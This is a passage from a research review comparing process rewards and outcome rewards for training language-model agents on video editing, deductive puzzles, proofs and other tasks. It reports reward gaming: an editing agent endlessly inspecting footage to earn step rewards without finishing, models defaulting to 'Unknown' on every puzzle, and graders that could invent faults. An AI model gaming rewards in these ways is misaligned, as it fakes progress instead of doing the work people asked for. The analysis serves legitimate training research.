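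Kim and colleagues also tested whether existing PRMs could choose among finished attempts. With both a mathematics PRM and a multi-domain one, picking the highest-scoring attempt gave worse answers as the number of candidates grew, and often did worse than a majority vote. These PRMs score text for coherence but not for whether a document supports it, so a larger pool gives them more plausible fabrications to choose from. Weighting the votes by the new PRM's scores did better than an unweighted majority vote on all three datasets.

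*The Imitation Game* (2026) similarly finds that two PRMs were of limited value on varied reasoning tasks, and attributes this to their being trained only on mathematics. When an experiment with an existing PRM fails, the cause may therefore lie more in the PRM than in the task.

### Video editing and decaying weights

The video-editing study gives the clearest case of a process reward that hurt performance. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, using 716 tasks from 43 films. A language-model judge scored every turn. They standardised each score against the scores for turns at the same position in other attempts, then added the result to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.5. In another run, they held the weight at 0.5 for 20 updates, lowered it to zero over the next ten and finished with the outcome reward alone.

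The four task types follow the stages of editing: selecting shots, ordering them, making a rough cut, and adding sound and transitions in a fine cut. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over four attempts at each of 81 tasks from new films. The last column gives the share of attempts that ran out of budget.

| Training | Selection | Ordering | Rough cut | Fine cut | Overall | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
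| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Decaying process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

(The 0.46 follows from the overall score and the other three.)

With a fixed weight, the agent kept inspecting footage and often never delivered an edit. It averaged 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 for outcome-only training. This resembles the WebShop pilot, in which searching scored well and buying scored badly. The editing agent may have behaved this way for the same reason, which is that preparation can look useful at every step while finishing reveals the agent's mistakes. The study doesn't compare the judge's scores for inspecting and delivering, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

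Decaying the weight let the agent keep some of the useful habits. It still viewed 130 frames per attempt, compared with 84 after outcome-only training, but it usually finished. On the three shorter types of task, its average score was about the same as after outcome-only training (0.568 versus 0.559).

The improvement came mainly on the fine cut. The paper's headline gain of 45.4% is relative, and the absolute gain is 0.092 on 26 tasks. Zhao and colleagues repeated the evaluation four times but do not report repeating the training. They also chose when to decay the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run deteriorate, so a developer starting on a new task would have to guess the schedule or go through a failed run first.

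The fine cut may benefit more because its attempts are long and uneven. The untrained agent averaged 87 turns on it and between 15 and 22 on the others. Zhao and colleagues measured how far good and bad turns mix within an attempt:

mixing = 2 × min(good, bad) ÷ (good + bad)

The mixing score is 0.67 for an attempt with ten good turns and five bad ones, and 0 for one with only good turns. It averaged 0.651 for the fine cut and between 0.297 and 0.390 for the other types. Outcome rewards mislead the policy most often where mixing is high. The same judge labelled the turns and supplied the process reward, so any bias it has affects both the measurement and the training.

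### Deductive puzzles

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, report the most complete failure. They built two sets of puzzles. One asks for the price of a dish, given statements that relate prices, and the other asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. In about half of the puzzles, they removed or changed something so that the conclusion no longer follows. The right answer to an unsolvable price puzzle is "Unknown".

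None of the many process rewards tried on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters provided a useful learning signal on either set of puzzles. The schemes divided traces by sentence, by line or by explicit markers, and either gave the reasoning its own reward or mixed that reward with the outcome reward. The scores came from a language-model judge, from matching intermediate values against the known ones, or from the policy's entropy.

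Liu and colleagues publish no scores for these attempts, so readers can't tell how close any of them came to working or whether the settings were reasonable. The failure is still surprising, because matching intermediate values is an accurate way to check a step and apparently worked well for Palandye and colleagues on grade-school problems.

Outcome-only GRPO also failed. On the price puzzles, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which was right for every unsolvable puzzle and wrong for every solvable one, so their accuracy was exactly 50%. Once a policy does this, the attempts in each group are either all correct or all incorrect, so the outcome reward can't change the policy. Before training, the models solved at most 0.7% of the solvable price puzzles, and at that rate all five attempts in a group fail 97% of the time.

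Adding a correct worked solution to each group helped. If five attempts earn 0 and the added solution earns 1, each attempt has an advantage of −0.45 and the solution has an advantage of +2.24, so the policy always has a correct solution to imitate. On the price puzzles, this raised the three models' scores to between 60.6% and 99.3%. Training on easier puzzles first raised two of the models above 94% but left the smallest at 50%. The steps of a correct solution therefore helped these policies as a demonstration, even though rewarding steps did not.

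### Proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model to grade the whole proof as 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model checks whether the faults the grader lists are real, since the grader could otherwise reach the right score by inventing faults. The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work and is rewarded for doing so accurately.

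With this kind of grading, the outcome reward and the process reward are almost the same. Trace B, whose two sign errors cancel, earns full marks from an answer check but should fail as a proof. However, the developer loses the independent check that makes a correctness gate safe. If the policy finds a flawed argument that the grader wrongly accepts, there is no answer key to catch the mistake.

Formal languages such as Lean remove most of that risk because the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Checking the outcome therefore also checks the steps. The formal statement may still fail to express the intended theorem, and any informal reasoning that the policy writes beforehand goes unchecked. Accepted proofs can also be rare, so partial credit for proving intermediate results could speed up learning, even though it isn't needed to rule out bad proofs.

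### Which features of a task matter

The table sets the main results beside the features that might explain them.

| Task | Natural steps | What a step's judge must know | Outcome check | Gain over training without process scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | none used | whether the reasoning is sound | unit tests | 3.6 points |
| Household tasks | actions | the task and the log so far | exact | 23.7 points |
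| Web shopping | actions | which product is right | exact | 13.1 points (7.8 on new goals) |
| Search questions | queries and reasoning turns | what the documents say | match with reference | 1.8 points |
| Fine cut of a trailer | turns | whether to continue or finish | language-model judge | 0.09 on a 0–1 scale, with decay |
| Deductive puzzles | derived values or inferences | arithmetic or logic | exact, but half are unsolvable | none |

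Natural step boundaries help because a policy can't split one action into several the way it can split a line of algebra. But clear steps aren't enough, since the deductive puzzles have them too, and the programming scheme doesn't use steps at all.

Whether a judge can assess a step when it happens seems to matter more. When an agent is looking for a cup, opening an unsearched cupboard is useful whether or not the attempt succeeds. But a purchase is good only if the product is right, and looking at the footage again is good only if the agent still has time to finish. For some code, tools can judge individual lines. For web applications, *BoT-GRPO* (2026) adds penalties at the lines that a compiler, a style checker or a language-model judge flags.

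A reliable outcome check limits the damage from a bad scorer. *ReCode* used unit tests to gate its process reward, so only code that passed could earn it, and its weak reward model did no visible harm. The editing agent also had an outcome reward but no gate, so it could earn process reward for inspecting footage regardless of how the edit turned out.

A process reward can add more when success is rare, up to a point. The untrained household agent succeeded 7.6% of the time, and its failed attempts contained many useful actions. The puzzle solvers almost never succeeded, and their attempts may have contained too little correct work to reinforce. Step scores also help more when attempts are long, because a single outcome reward covers 50 actions in a household task but perhaps five lines in a short calculation.

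Process scores should be more useful when answers are easy to guess, because outcome rewards then reinforce more bad reasoning. In pairwise judging, for example, many correct verdicts rest on flawed critiques. But the deductive puzzles show that a default answer can earn so much reward that the policy stops trying to reason. The studies of code, agents and search measure success much more thoroughly than they measure whether successful attempts are sound, so they may miss the benefit process rewards should bring when guessing is easy.
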